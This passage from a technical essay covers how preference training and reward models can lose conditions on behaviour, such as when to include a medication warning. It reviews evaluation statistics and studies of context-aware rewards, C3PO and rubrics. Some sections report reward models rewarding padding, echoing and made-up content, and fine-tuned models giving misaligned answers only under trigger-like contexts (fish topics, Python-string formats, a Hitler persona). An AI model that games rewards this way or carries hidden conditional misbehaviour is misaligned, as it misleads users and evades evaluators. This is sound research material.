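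Their regression has a separate term for each prompt, which absorbs anything that raises or lowers both scores together. It has no interaction terms, so the 2.09 is an average over prompts where harmlessness matters a great deal and prompts where it hardly matters. Developers could add the missing interaction by fitting the label regression from earlier to the reward gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap is a log-odds, so the two sets of coefficients are comparable. If h is −3 in the labels and close to zero in the reward gaps, the reward model has lost a condition that the data contained.

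Revel and colleagues also report "alignment resistance" of 26%, the share of pairs in the dataset where the trained model scored the response that people had rejected above the one they chose. This is the complement of 74% accuracy, which is ordinary for a dataset like this. GPT-4 Turbo's tags favoured the human choice on only 34% of the pairs that the model got wrong both before and after training on HH-RLHF, compared with 86% of those it got right both times. Many of the errors could therefore come from noisy labels, or from labellers applying a condition that neither model captured, and the regression can't distinguish the two. Still, the pairs that the model got wrong both times are a reasonable place for a developer to start looking for unlisted conditions. The tags need checking too, because some of them changed when a different language model did the tagging.

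Newer methods can find biases without a fixed list of features. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose biases and refine its proposals over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favours responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found familiar problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models.

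*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed explanation by editing responses. Given two responses and the reward model's scores, a language model suggests specific behaviours that might explain the difference. A second model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples for training the explainer with DPO, and an equal number that fail become the rejected ones.

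Training on this feedback helped. For three reward models, 41–48% of the best explainers' explanations passed both tests, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o and 19–23% for an older method with a fixed list of attributes. More than half of the explanations still failed at least one test, so developers need to run the edits rather than rely on the explanation alone.

From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six behaviours that seemed to earn reward without improving the answer:

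- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's own details
- widening the scope of the answer
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

The last of these is closely related to conditional caveats. In the paper's example, someone asks what accuracy to expect from a model, and the altered answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate. Such a caveat is valuable only if there are grounds for the number, and is otherwise misleading. The reward for repeating the user's details could also make a matched-pair test unreliable. A response that begins "As a pharmacist, you will know" may win under the clinician's prompt because it echoes the prompt, even if the rest is written for patients.

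He and colleagues then used the six behaviours to build corrective training data, adding each behaviour to responses that people had already rejected. On RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial features can fool a reward model, the corrective data raised RM-Mistral-7B's score from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from further training rather than from the added behaviours. For a stronger Skywork model, the corrective data added only one percentage point.

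The reward model may learn that caveats are bad for everyone, as with Bharadwaj and colleagues' correction for jargon. A developer could use the editing test to check this by adding the paracetamol warning to N under a lay user's prompt and again under a clinician's, then seeing whether the score rises in the first case and falls in the second. Sorting the failed edits by prompt might also reveal conditions nobody had listed, because a behaviour that raises the score for some users and lowers it for others would look like an unreliable explanation in the overall average.

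## Testing the trained assistant with and without the condition

Even if a reward model gets every matched pair right, the assistant trained with it can ignore the condition, because policy training can itself spread a behaviour to prompts that don't meet the condition. Developers therefore have to test the assistant's answers to in-scope, near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, both before and after training. C3PO, a training method covered in the next section, uses the same three kinds of prompt.

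### Choosing the prompts

Suppose developers use preference training to teach an assistant to leave out the paracetamol warning when answering clinicians. The in-scope prompts are medication questions from clinicians. The near-scope prompts are the same questions from lay users, plus harder cases, such as a pharmacist who wants text for a patient leaflet or a user who mentions that their wife is a nurse.

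The out-of-scope prompts should cover other topics that still call for a warning, such as mixing cleaning products. A question about the Haitian Revolution would be useless because no sensible answer contains a safety warning that training could remove.

These invented figures give the share of answers with no warning:

| Model | Clinicians, medication questions | Lay users, medication questions | Household safety questions |
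|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 2% | 1% |
| After training, condition kept | 90% | 2% | 1% |
| After training, spread to similar prompts | 90% | 8% | 1% |
| After training, spread everywhere | 90% | 45% | 40% |

A developer who tested only clinicians and household questions could not tell the second row from the third. Near-scope prompts are the most informative because they differ from the in-scope prompts in little except the condition, so a behaviour that has started to spread will usually appear there first. The in-scope prompts are still necessary because a training run that taught the model nothing would leave the other two columns unchanged, making the behaviour seem perfectly confined.

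The "before" measurement should come from the checkpoint just before preference training, with the same system prompt and sampling settings. Preference training may also remove some warnings by making answers shorter overall. To separate this effect from that of the clinicians' comparisons, developers can train a second model on the same data without those comparisons.

### Choosing and checking the grader

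A word search is enough to count mentions of goblins, but warnings can be worded in many ways, so developers usually have a language model grade the answers. The grading question should be narrow, such as "Does this answer say that other medicines may contain paracetamol?" The grader's prompt shouldn't include who asked the question or which checkpoint wrote the answer. If the prompt identifies the user as a pharmacist, the grade may reflect whether a warning was appropriate instead of whether the answer contained one.

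Graders make mistakes, and the mistakes don't cancel out. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation between the true rate θ and the rate that a grader reports:

reported rate = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the share of answers with the behaviour that the grader catches, and q₀ is the share of answers without it that the grader correctly passes. Suppose a grader catches 90% of the answers that lack a warning and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the true share of answers lacking a warning rises from 2% to 8%, the measured share rises from 6.7% to 11.8%. The difference shrinks only slightly, from 6 points to 5.1, but the fourfold increase looks less than twofold because false alarms can easily outnumber real cases when a behaviour is rare.

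Developers can undo the distortion if they know the error rates:

θ = (reported rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₀ and q₁ from a sample that people have also labelled, and giving a confidence interval for the corrected rate. A random sample of 200 near-scope answers would contain only about four without a warning, which is too few to estimate q₁. Answers to clinicians would supply more examples without a warning, but they could be used for this estimate only if the grader is equally reliable on both kinds of answer.

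People should label answers from both checkpoints, because training can change how often the grader errs. Suppose training makes answers terser without removing any warnings, and the grader misses more of the shorter warnings, so that it wrongly flags 9% of the answers that contain one instead of 5%. The true rate of missing warnings is still 2%, but the reported rate rises to 10.6%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 6.6%, which wrongly suggests that training removed warnings.

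Fiedler found an even worse case in real data. The denominator in the correction measures a grader's quality, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). On biology questions, the language model Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers and 0.09 when grading another's. In a biology comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

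### How many prompts the test needs

Take the third row of the table, where the share of lay users who get no warning rises from 2% to 8%. With 200 prompts per measurement, that is 4 answers before training and 16 after. The usual 95% interval for the rise is

0.06 ± 1.96 × √( 0.02 × 0.98 / 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 200 )

or about 2 to 10 points. With 50 prompts, the same percentages come from 1 answer and 4 answers, and the interval runs from about −2.5 to 14.5 points. It includes zero, so the developers could not rule out chance.

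They also couldn't conclude that the behaviour had stayed within its condition, because the same interval allows a rise of 14 points. To show that it had, they would need to decide in advance how large a rise they would tolerate and check that the whole interval lies below it. If the rate were 2% both before and after, testing 200 prompts each time would give a margin of plus or minus 2.7 points, just enough to rule out a rise of 3 points.

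Using the same prompts before and after training makes the estimate slightly more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends taking the difference on each question rather than comparing two averages. If three of the four prompts from lay users that got no warning before training also get none afterwards, the interval narrows to between 2.4 and 9.6 points. The gain in precision is much larger for common behaviours that depend heavily on the prompt.

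Ten answers to each of 20 prompts provide less information than 200 independent tests if answers to the same prompt are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error grows from 4.2 points to 9.9, and the interval again includes zero. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, cites evidence that standard errors can more than triple once the calculation accounts for repeated samples. Paraphrases cause the same problem, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) computes its uncertainty by resampling whole questions along with all their paraphrases. It also uses a check that takes little compute and that any developer can copy. The check compares two sets of answers from the same model, where any apparent change must be noise.

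### Absolute and relative changes

In the third row, the share of answers without a warning rises by 30 points for clinicians and 6 points for lay users, making it 1.5 times as high for clinicians and four times as high for lay users. Judging by the absolute increases, training seems to have mostly kept the behaviour within its condition, but by the relative increases, the behaviour seems to have spread more outside the condition than inside it.

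The absolute and relative changes are both correct, but they have different uses. A developer can use the absolute change to see how many people the problem affects, here six more lay users in every hundred. The relative change can reveal a spreading habit while it is still rare, as OpenAI's goblins were, when a difference in points, such as the narrowness measure, would barely show it.

A relative change from a low starting rate is also very uncertain. With 4 answers before and 16 after, the 95% interval for the fourfold increase is about 1.4 to 12 times. Reporting the raw counts lets readers calculate either figure and judge how much to trust it.

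### When the preference stays fixed and the situation changes

Some assistants store notes about a user and add them to later prompts. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether a model can identify when a stored preference applies.

*PairPref* has 1,227 pairs of situations built around 45 preferences. Within each pair, the preference and the request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation. In one pair, a user who insists on single-origin coffee poured by hand asks what to buy in a market hall. They have plenty of credit in one situation and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

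The researchers tested eight models in two ways. In the selection test, the model picks one of four written replies, and in the free-writing test it composes its own. A pair counts as a success only if the model handles both situations correctly. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Selection, both right | Free writing, both right | Free writing, preference used both times |
|---|---|---|---|
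| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Picking at random would succeed on 12.5% of pairs in the selection test. The two tests have different scoring rules, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. But even when a model had picked the right reply both times for a pair, it used the preference in both of its own answers 72–92% of the time. A multiple-choice test can therefore make an assistant look much better at applying a condition than it is.

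The free-writing scores may be too harsh. When credit was short, Claude Opus 5 picked the house drip coffee from the four replies, but its own answer advised the user to "skip the urn" and walk to another café. The benchmark counts this as a failure, though some coffee drinkers would welcome the advice. A language model graded the written answers, and the researchers did not compare its grades with human grades. They also excluded pairs with hedged answers, such as those recommending one thing if the user is alone and another if they have company. The scores therefore don't cover assistants that state the condition and let the user apply it.

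To find where models go wrong, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, asked four open-weight models to label each remembered preference as one to apply or one to suppress. On BenchPreS, a benchmark about formal communication, Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99% of the preferences it should suppress. But when it wrote the response, those same preferences leaked in heavily, with an average score of 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

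Next, the models had to write down their labels and then answer in one response. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model followed a wrong label in more cases than it failed to follow a right one. Ministral-3-8B suppressed 84% of the inapplicable BenchPreS preferences when it only had to label them, but just 19% when it also had to answer.

To see what had changed, Jang and colleagues read a score directly from the model's output probabilities:

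s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

Telling a model that it would have to write an answer afterwards raised this score in every combination, before the model had written any of the answer. For Gemma on BenchPreS, the average rise was about 5.2, which multiplies the odds of "apply" by roughly 175. Telling the model to write a fixed sentence afterwards had no such effect. The models still ranked applicable preferences above inapplicable ones about as well as before, so they had become more likely to apply any preference, whether or not it was applicable.

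When Gemma made the decision in a separate call and was then given its own labels, its leakage on BenchPreS fell from 9.44 to 1.06. Leakage fell less, from 6.77 to 4.93, on a dataset where earlier conversation only implied the preferences. Asking an assistant whether a clinician needs the paracetamol warning is therefore no substitute for testing how it answers the clinician's question.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests five ways of using or misusing memory. The task closest to a lost condition is "contextual scope control", where a remembered preference doesn't apply to the current request. For example, a user who normally wants the cheapest way to travel is now planning a trip with tired parents, and knee pain is a concern. With the whole earlier conversation in its prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 79% of these questions correctly and followed the inapplicable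 preference in 17%.

With Mem0, a system that stores compact notes instead, accuracy dropped to 28%, but the model followed the inapplicable preference in only 21% of cases. So at least half of its answers were wrong in some other way, perhaps because the notes left out details of the situation. A developer who looked only at accuracy would badly overestimate how often the model over-applied the preference.

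The benchmark also shows why a test needs cases where the preference should apply. When the model had the full conversation, telling it to use preferences only when appropriate raised accuracy by 31.6 points on questions where a preference conflicted with evidence. But on questions where the model should have used the preference, the same instruction lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points across the settings tested.

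All three studies test how a model uses a preference when it answers. None compares a model before and after preference training, so a failure on these benchmarks does not by itself show that training caused it. When the PairPref researchers removed the remembered preferences from the prompt, the models' answers mostly stopped reflecting them, so the preferences that appeared in the failed answers came from the prompt. Preference training may have taught the models to use any preference they find there, but showing that would require comparing the models before and after training.

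### Behaviours that return under prompts like the training data

A behaviour can also seem to have disappeared when it has only become conditional. *Conditional misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and tested it on general questions in matched versions, with and without a reference to fish or the sea. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. The rate was 0% when the user was bored on a road trip and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

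The format of a prompt can have a larger effect than its subject. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless chat and code with deliberate security flaws. Even when 90% of the mixture was flawed code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the coding data. With the same system prompt, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% flawed code had a rate of 22.3%.

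The effect varies by model. GPT-4.1 models trained on requests for flawed code "for educational purposes" gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test prompt had a similar framing, but GPT-4o models hardly showed the effect. Most of these experiments used small supervised training runs on data chosen to be harmful, so they are good evidence that standard tests can miss a behaviour, but not of how often this happens in deployed assistants. The paper cites earlier work on a more realistic training pipeline, where safety training removed misalignment from chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests in which the model carried out tasks with tools.

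A test needs prompts that resemble the training data as well as ordinary ones. If the clinicians' comparisons all came from a hospital form with numbered fields, the developers should put some lay users' questions into the same form, because the assistant may have learned to drop the warning whenever a prompt has numbered fields.

Developers often don't know which features of the data matter. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built a search tool called SURF to help find them. A language model writes prompts that combine features such as formal vocabulary or a demand for a yes-or-no answer, and a grader scores the responses. SURF then draws more often on the features that produced the worst responses. In one failure the paper reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by saying that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

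When SURF searched for unwarranted contradictions of this kind, 52% of the final prompts produced one from Haiku 4.5. That figure measures how well the search worked, not how often users see the problem. Developers would still need to add the features SURF finds to an ordinary test set and measure how often the contradictions occur there.

### Tracing a failure to its source

If the assistant leaves out warnings for lay users, the developers should first run the same prompts without stored memories, a system prompt or outside filters. They should then run them on the checkpoint from before preference training. If that checkpoint fails just as often, the cause probably lies in an earlier training stage. Murray and colleagues found such a case in Tülu 3, a model with public training data. The model tended to write unrequested code when a prompt used formal words. The word "elucidate" appeared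 about 2,000 times in its supervised fine-tuning data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset.

If the failure begins during preference training, the checks from the previous section narrow down the cause:

| Labels contain the condition | Reward model applies it | Assistant applies it | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Labels |
| Yes | No | No | Reward model |
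| Yes | Yes | No | Policy training |

The reward model should score the assistant's actual failures as well as prepared answers like W and N. It may rank W and N correctly for lay users but overrate something unusual in the answers the policy has learned to write.

Another test is to sample 16 answers per prompt from the starting model and keep the one the reward model scores highest. This applies the reward without changing any weights, so a behaviour cannot spread from one prompt to another. If the chosen answers to lay users often lack the warning, the reward is at fault. If they include it but the trained assistant leaves it out, policy training is the more likely cause, though harder optimisation may also have exposed errors in the reward that 16 samples did not.

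With DPO, developers can instead calculate the policy's implied rewards for matched pairs. If the gap between W and N is the same for lay users and clinicians, the policy has not learned the condition from the comparisons. If the gap changes correctly between the two groups but the assistant still omits the warning, the omission has probably spread to responses the comparisons did not cover.

Retraining a model with a change to one stage gives the strongest evidence. Tülu 3's training data included about 250 questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", paired with answers that rejected the premise. The trained model then wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues retrained it with fewer of these examples, or with added questions that had true premises, and both changes reduced the false denials. The retrained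 models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises. This was supervised training, but developers could run the same test on preference data by adding comparisons from lay users and checking whether the warnings return.

Testing one retrained model may not be enough, because results can vary between training runs. In an experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, researchers trained the same model ten times with different random seeds, on data that included answers in the persona of Hitler. Under one harmless-looking system prompt, some of the models never identified themselves as Hitler, while others did in up to 90% of their answers.

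## Training methods that keep the condition

Developers who know which stage of training lost a condition can choose a method that protects it at that stage. They can show the reward model the context of each judgement, turn a written instruction into training data that also covers prompts where the instruction doesn't apply, or grade each answer against a rubric written for its prompt. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on small models and synthetic preferences, and nobody seems to have compared all three on the same condition.

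### Giving the reward model the context

Pitis and colleagues split the comparison of two responses into two steps. First, a person or model selects a context, such as "the user is a hospital pharmacist". A context-aware reward model then scores each response based on that context and the prompt.

Their argument for the split is a bound on the error in the reward gap. Let p(z | x) be the true probability of context z given prompt x, and let Δ_z be the true reward gap in that context. Hats mark the model's estimates. If the overall gap is the average over contexts, then

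|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z | x) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|

The left-hand sum is the error in predicting preferences when the context is known. The right-hand sum is the error in inferring the context, which counts for more when the model's predicted preferences depend strongly on the context.

Suppose a user writes, "I'm on nights on the renal unit. What's the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?", and 90% of people who write this are clinicians. With the gaps from the first section (3 for lay users and −1 for clinicians), the overall gap should be 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, which favours N. If a reward model estimates the gaps as 2.5 and −0.5 and the chance that the user is a clinician as only 60%, its overall gap is 0.4 × 2.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which favours W.

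| What the developers correct | Estimated gap (W minus N) | Response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | W |
| The preferences in each context | 0.6 | W |
| The inference about who is asking | −0.2 | N |

The prediction error here is 0.5 and the inference error is 0.9. Their total of 1.4 is just above the actual error of 1.3, and correcting the inference error changes the choice.

The bound holds for any set of contexts, so it doesn't show that the split makes the problem easier. For example, if the context were the sentence "The preferred response is W", predicting the preference would be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as the original task. Pitis and colleagues expect a smooth trade-off in which more specific contexts are easier to apply but harder to infer.

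To train a context-aware reward model, developers need comparisons that it can't get right without the context. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate over 20,000 such comparisons, in pairs. The two comparisons in a pair have the same prompt and responses but different contexts and opposite labels. In one pair, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response covering nutrition and history suits the context of a student's nutrition project, while the one covering sales and supply chains suits that of a business competition.

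The contexts come in two versions. A criterion states what a good response should contain, while a scenario describes the user's situation, and the model must infer what that situation calls for. The researchers designed the items to be clear-cut, and in a small check, people agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

They then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral reward model on about 34,000 items from this dataset and a general preference dataset. The table shows the model's accuracy when given the context. Multifaceted Bench, a dataset from another research group, uses system prompts as contexts.

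| Model | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, before this training | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Mistral reward model, after this training | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

Without the context, all of these models score about 50%. The gain on Multifaceted Bench is the best evidence that the training taught a general skill, because its items came from a different source.

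The result for scenarios also shows that reward models can learn to apply a stated context if the training data require it, which Dou and colleagues' experiment left open. Their reward model, trained on ordinary preference data, got both scenarios right in only 19% of these pairs. A model with 96.2% accuracy gets both right in at least 92% of pairs, assuming that the two halves are equally hard.

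The trained model still ignored some unfamiliar contexts. When Pitis and colleagues told it to rate bad responses above good ones, it should have disagreed with nearly all the human votes in a sample from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). Instead, it agreed with 51.8%, down from 64.8% before training.

The trained model also gained little from more ordinary contexts on the same human votes. GPT-4 guessed a context for each of 1,000 votes from the prompt and the two responses. With these guesses, the trained model matched 78.1% of the votes, compared with 77.2% without any context. The original Mistral model did slightly better with the same guesses, at 79.3%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen, the trained model's accuracy rose to 90.9%. Contexts written this way partly give away the answer, but the increase suggests that poor guesses about the context had limited the model's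 accuracy.

### Inferring the context from earlier choices

A user's past choices may reveal a context that nobody has stated. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 label their test set as five invented users would. GPT-4 then wrote a profile of each user from some of that user's choices on other prompts. The trained reward model was 52.8% accurate without a profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the real profile.

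A long profile creates a different problem, because most of it is irrelevant to the current question. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reward models and language model judges a profile with about 200 statements of a user's values and four of the user's style preferences. The best models chose the right response less than 75% of the time, compared with over 99% when given only the relevant statements. The 99% is partly a result of selection, because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions. Even so, the drop shows that the models often failed to find or use the relevant part of the profile.

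Another option is to put the user's past comparisons in the reward model's prompt, with each response marked as chosen or rejected. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Context Is Not Enough* by swapping the marks, so that the history described someone with the opposite tastes. Only 14% of the reward models' initially correct predictions changed.

The models did use the history in some way. On one dataset, including the history raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%. The model had probably learned shortcuts, such as recognising users by the questions they had asked before.

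Wang and colleagues' alternative stores the choices in a temporary copy of some of the model's weights. For each past comparison, the model computes internal representations k⁺ and k⁻ of the chosen and rejected responses, then updates the weights:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here W is the weight matrix, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η sets the step size. After the update, responses that resemble the ones the user chose score higher. In a simplified version of the network, reversing the labels exactly reverses the adjustment, though a prediction changes only if the adjustment outweighs the model's general preference. In the experiments, reversing the labels changed 78% of predictions. With a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on the three test datasets rose from 53% to 75%, from 60% to 64%, and from 51% to 61%.

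These tests used simulated users and did not measure whether a preference learned on one subject spreads to another. A clinician who always picks short answers about medicines may still want a full explanation of a tax form. Each representation covers both the prompt and the response, so the adjustment could be stronger for similar questions, but a preference learned this way might also lose its condition.

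Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that a model needs more than past choices to adapt to people unlike those in its training data. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can't always recover a new person's reward from choices, however many it is given. This is because choices depend on the reward gap between options through a curve that flattens as the gap grows, and the model's fixed linear calculation can't undo that curve for everyone.

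The theorem is about that simplified model, though, and doesn't show that the choices lack the necessary information. If people's choices follow Bradley–Terry probabilities and the pairs vary enough, unlimited choices determine the reward. But in practice, it's hard to tell from a few choices how strong a preference is.

Sun and colleagues therefore add response time, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making,

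reward gap = ½ × (average choice / average response time)

where a choice counts as +1 or −1 and time is in the model's own units. Someone with a gap of 3 picks the better response 95% of the time, and someone with a gap of 6 picks it 99.8% of the time. These rates are hard to tell apart, but the average decision takes 0.15 units in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

Adding response times raised a GPT-2 model's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for simulated people unlike those in the training data, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for simulated people like them. In an experiment where 42 real people chose between foods, accuracy for unfamiliar people rose from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model saw 16 earlier choices. Response times may be less useful for comparing an assistant's answers, because a labeller may take longer over an answer just because it is longer. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge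 that reliable times may be hard to collect.

### Turning an instruction into training data

A developer often has one sentence of feedback and no comparisons. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call preference training the "maximal compression" of verbal feedback because it reduces a judgement to a single number. The original sentence may state the condition outright, so it makes sense to start with that sentence.

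Stephan and colleagues keep the condition with C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization). For example, given the instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone, GPT-4 first lists categories of prompts where the instruction might matter, such as "Data structures in various languages". It then writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each category. The out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection of general requests.

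The model being trained first answers every prompt normally. It then revises its answers to follow the instruction, but only for prompts where the instruction applies. Each revised answer becomes the preferred response in a comparison, and the original becomes the rejected one.

| Prompt | Example | Training |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope | "How can I implement backprop in Python?" | DPO, preferring the revised answer to the original |
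| Near-scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | Ordinary fine-tuning towards the original answer |
| Out-of-scope | "Can you explain relativity in a paragraph?" | Ordinary fine-tuning towards the original answer |

The combined loss is

loss = DPO loss (in-scope) + λ₁ × fine-tuning loss (out-of-scope) + λ₂ × fine-tuning loss (near-scope)

The fine-tuning loss is the negative log-probability of the original answer, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. The two terms they weight serve the same purpose as the penalty in persona-preserving regularization.

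Because the preferred answers all come from revision and the rejected ones from first attempts, the ideal result of the DPO part has a simple form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_orig(y | x) × ( π_rev(y | x) / π_orig(y | x) )^(1/β)

Here π_orig is the probability of an answer as a first attempt, and π_rev is its probability as a revision. Suppose 10% of first attempts and 60% of revisions contain only code. With β = 1, the ideal policy writes only code 60% of the time, as the revisions do. With β = 0.5, it does so about 95% of the time, so training can make a behaviour more consistent than it was in the revisions.

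Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on 100 pieces of feedback, half written by them and half by GPT-4. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct for each piece and compared the new answers with the original model's. The adherence score, from −1 to 1, measures how much better the new answers follow the feedback on in-scope prompts. A second score measures the average size of that change, in either direction, on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts.

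| Method | Adherence in scope | Change outside scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers, plus original answers outside scope | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on in-scope prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

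According to the paper's abstract, C3PO reduces over-generalisation by 30% compared with putting the feedback in the prompt. The table shows a larger effect. The change outside scope fell from 0.503 to 0.150, a drop of 35 points, or 70%. Adherence also fell, from 0.677 to 0.563, or about 17%.

DPO on in-scope prompts alone did worse than C3PO in both columns. The out-of-scope examples therefore seem to have helped the model follow the feedback where it applied, as well as ignore it elsewhere, perhaps because they kept DPO from damaging the model's answers in general.

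GPT-4 graded most of the answers, and fixed rules graded the rest. The second score ignores the direction of each change, so random grading errors add to it instead of canceling out, and some of the 0.150 may be noise. On the other hand, the in-scope and near-scope test prompts came from the same categories as the training prompts, which probably made the boundary easier to find than it would be in real use.

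Developers may need an assistant to follow several instructions at once. C3PO produces a small set of changes to the model's weights for each piece of feedback, and Stephan and colleagues added two of these sets together. Across ten pairs, the combined models followed both pieces of feedback about as well as separate models did, and their behavior changed no more where the feedback didn't apply. The experiment combined only two sets at a time, and small errors could add up over dozens of instructions.

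All of these results come from one model released in 2023, and apparently no one has published a test of C3PO on a newer one. Later papers tend to cite the idea without repeating the experiment. *More Than a Score* (2026), for example, lists synthetic preference data that limits changes in unrelated contexts as one way to train on written feedback. Newer models may be better at judging whether an instruction applies, which would make C3PO less necessary. But the problem has not disappeared, since the models in the PairPref tests often used a remembered preference where it didn't belong.

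*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains the policy with the written feedback as an input. The model learns which kinds of answer go with which feedback, so the developer can request one kind by supplying the feedback that goes with it. This keeps more of the original judgement than a label does, but someone still has to decide which feedback to supply for each prompt. The researchers also had to filter out comments on length, because concise answers earned approving feedback, training on them made later answers even shorter, and answer length eventually collapsed.

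### Grading with a rubric for each prompt

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response, usually with a weight for each. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for every training prompt. In one version of their method, a second model checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

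r(x, y) = Σ_j w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ_j w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

The condition can enter when the model writes the rubric. For the paracetamol question, two rubrics might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight for lay user | Weight for clinician | W meets it | N meets it |
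|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct maximum dose | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that other medicines may contain paracetamol | 0.7 | None | Yes | No |
| Leaves out basic safety advice | None | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Is brief | 0.3 | 0.3 | No | Yes |

For a lay user, W scores 0.85 and N scores 0.65. For a clinician, W scores 0.5 and N scores 1. If the developers instead used one generic rubric that gave equal weight to the correct dose, the warning and brevity, both answers would score two-thirds for either user, and the scores would no longer favor including the warning for lay users and omitting it for clinicians.

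Rubrics can also correct some of the spread during policy training, which a reward that is neutral outside the condition cannot do. If the training prompts include lay users' questions and their rubrics require the warning, the policy loses reward whenever it omits it. For the emoji instruction, the rubric for the birthday message would need its own criterion about emojis, or the reward there would stay neutral.

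Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. Their best variant gives the grader the whole rubric and asks for one overall score. In relative terms, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with training on a grader's overall score without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, which the researchers attribute to requirements the list missed.

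In a smaller experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

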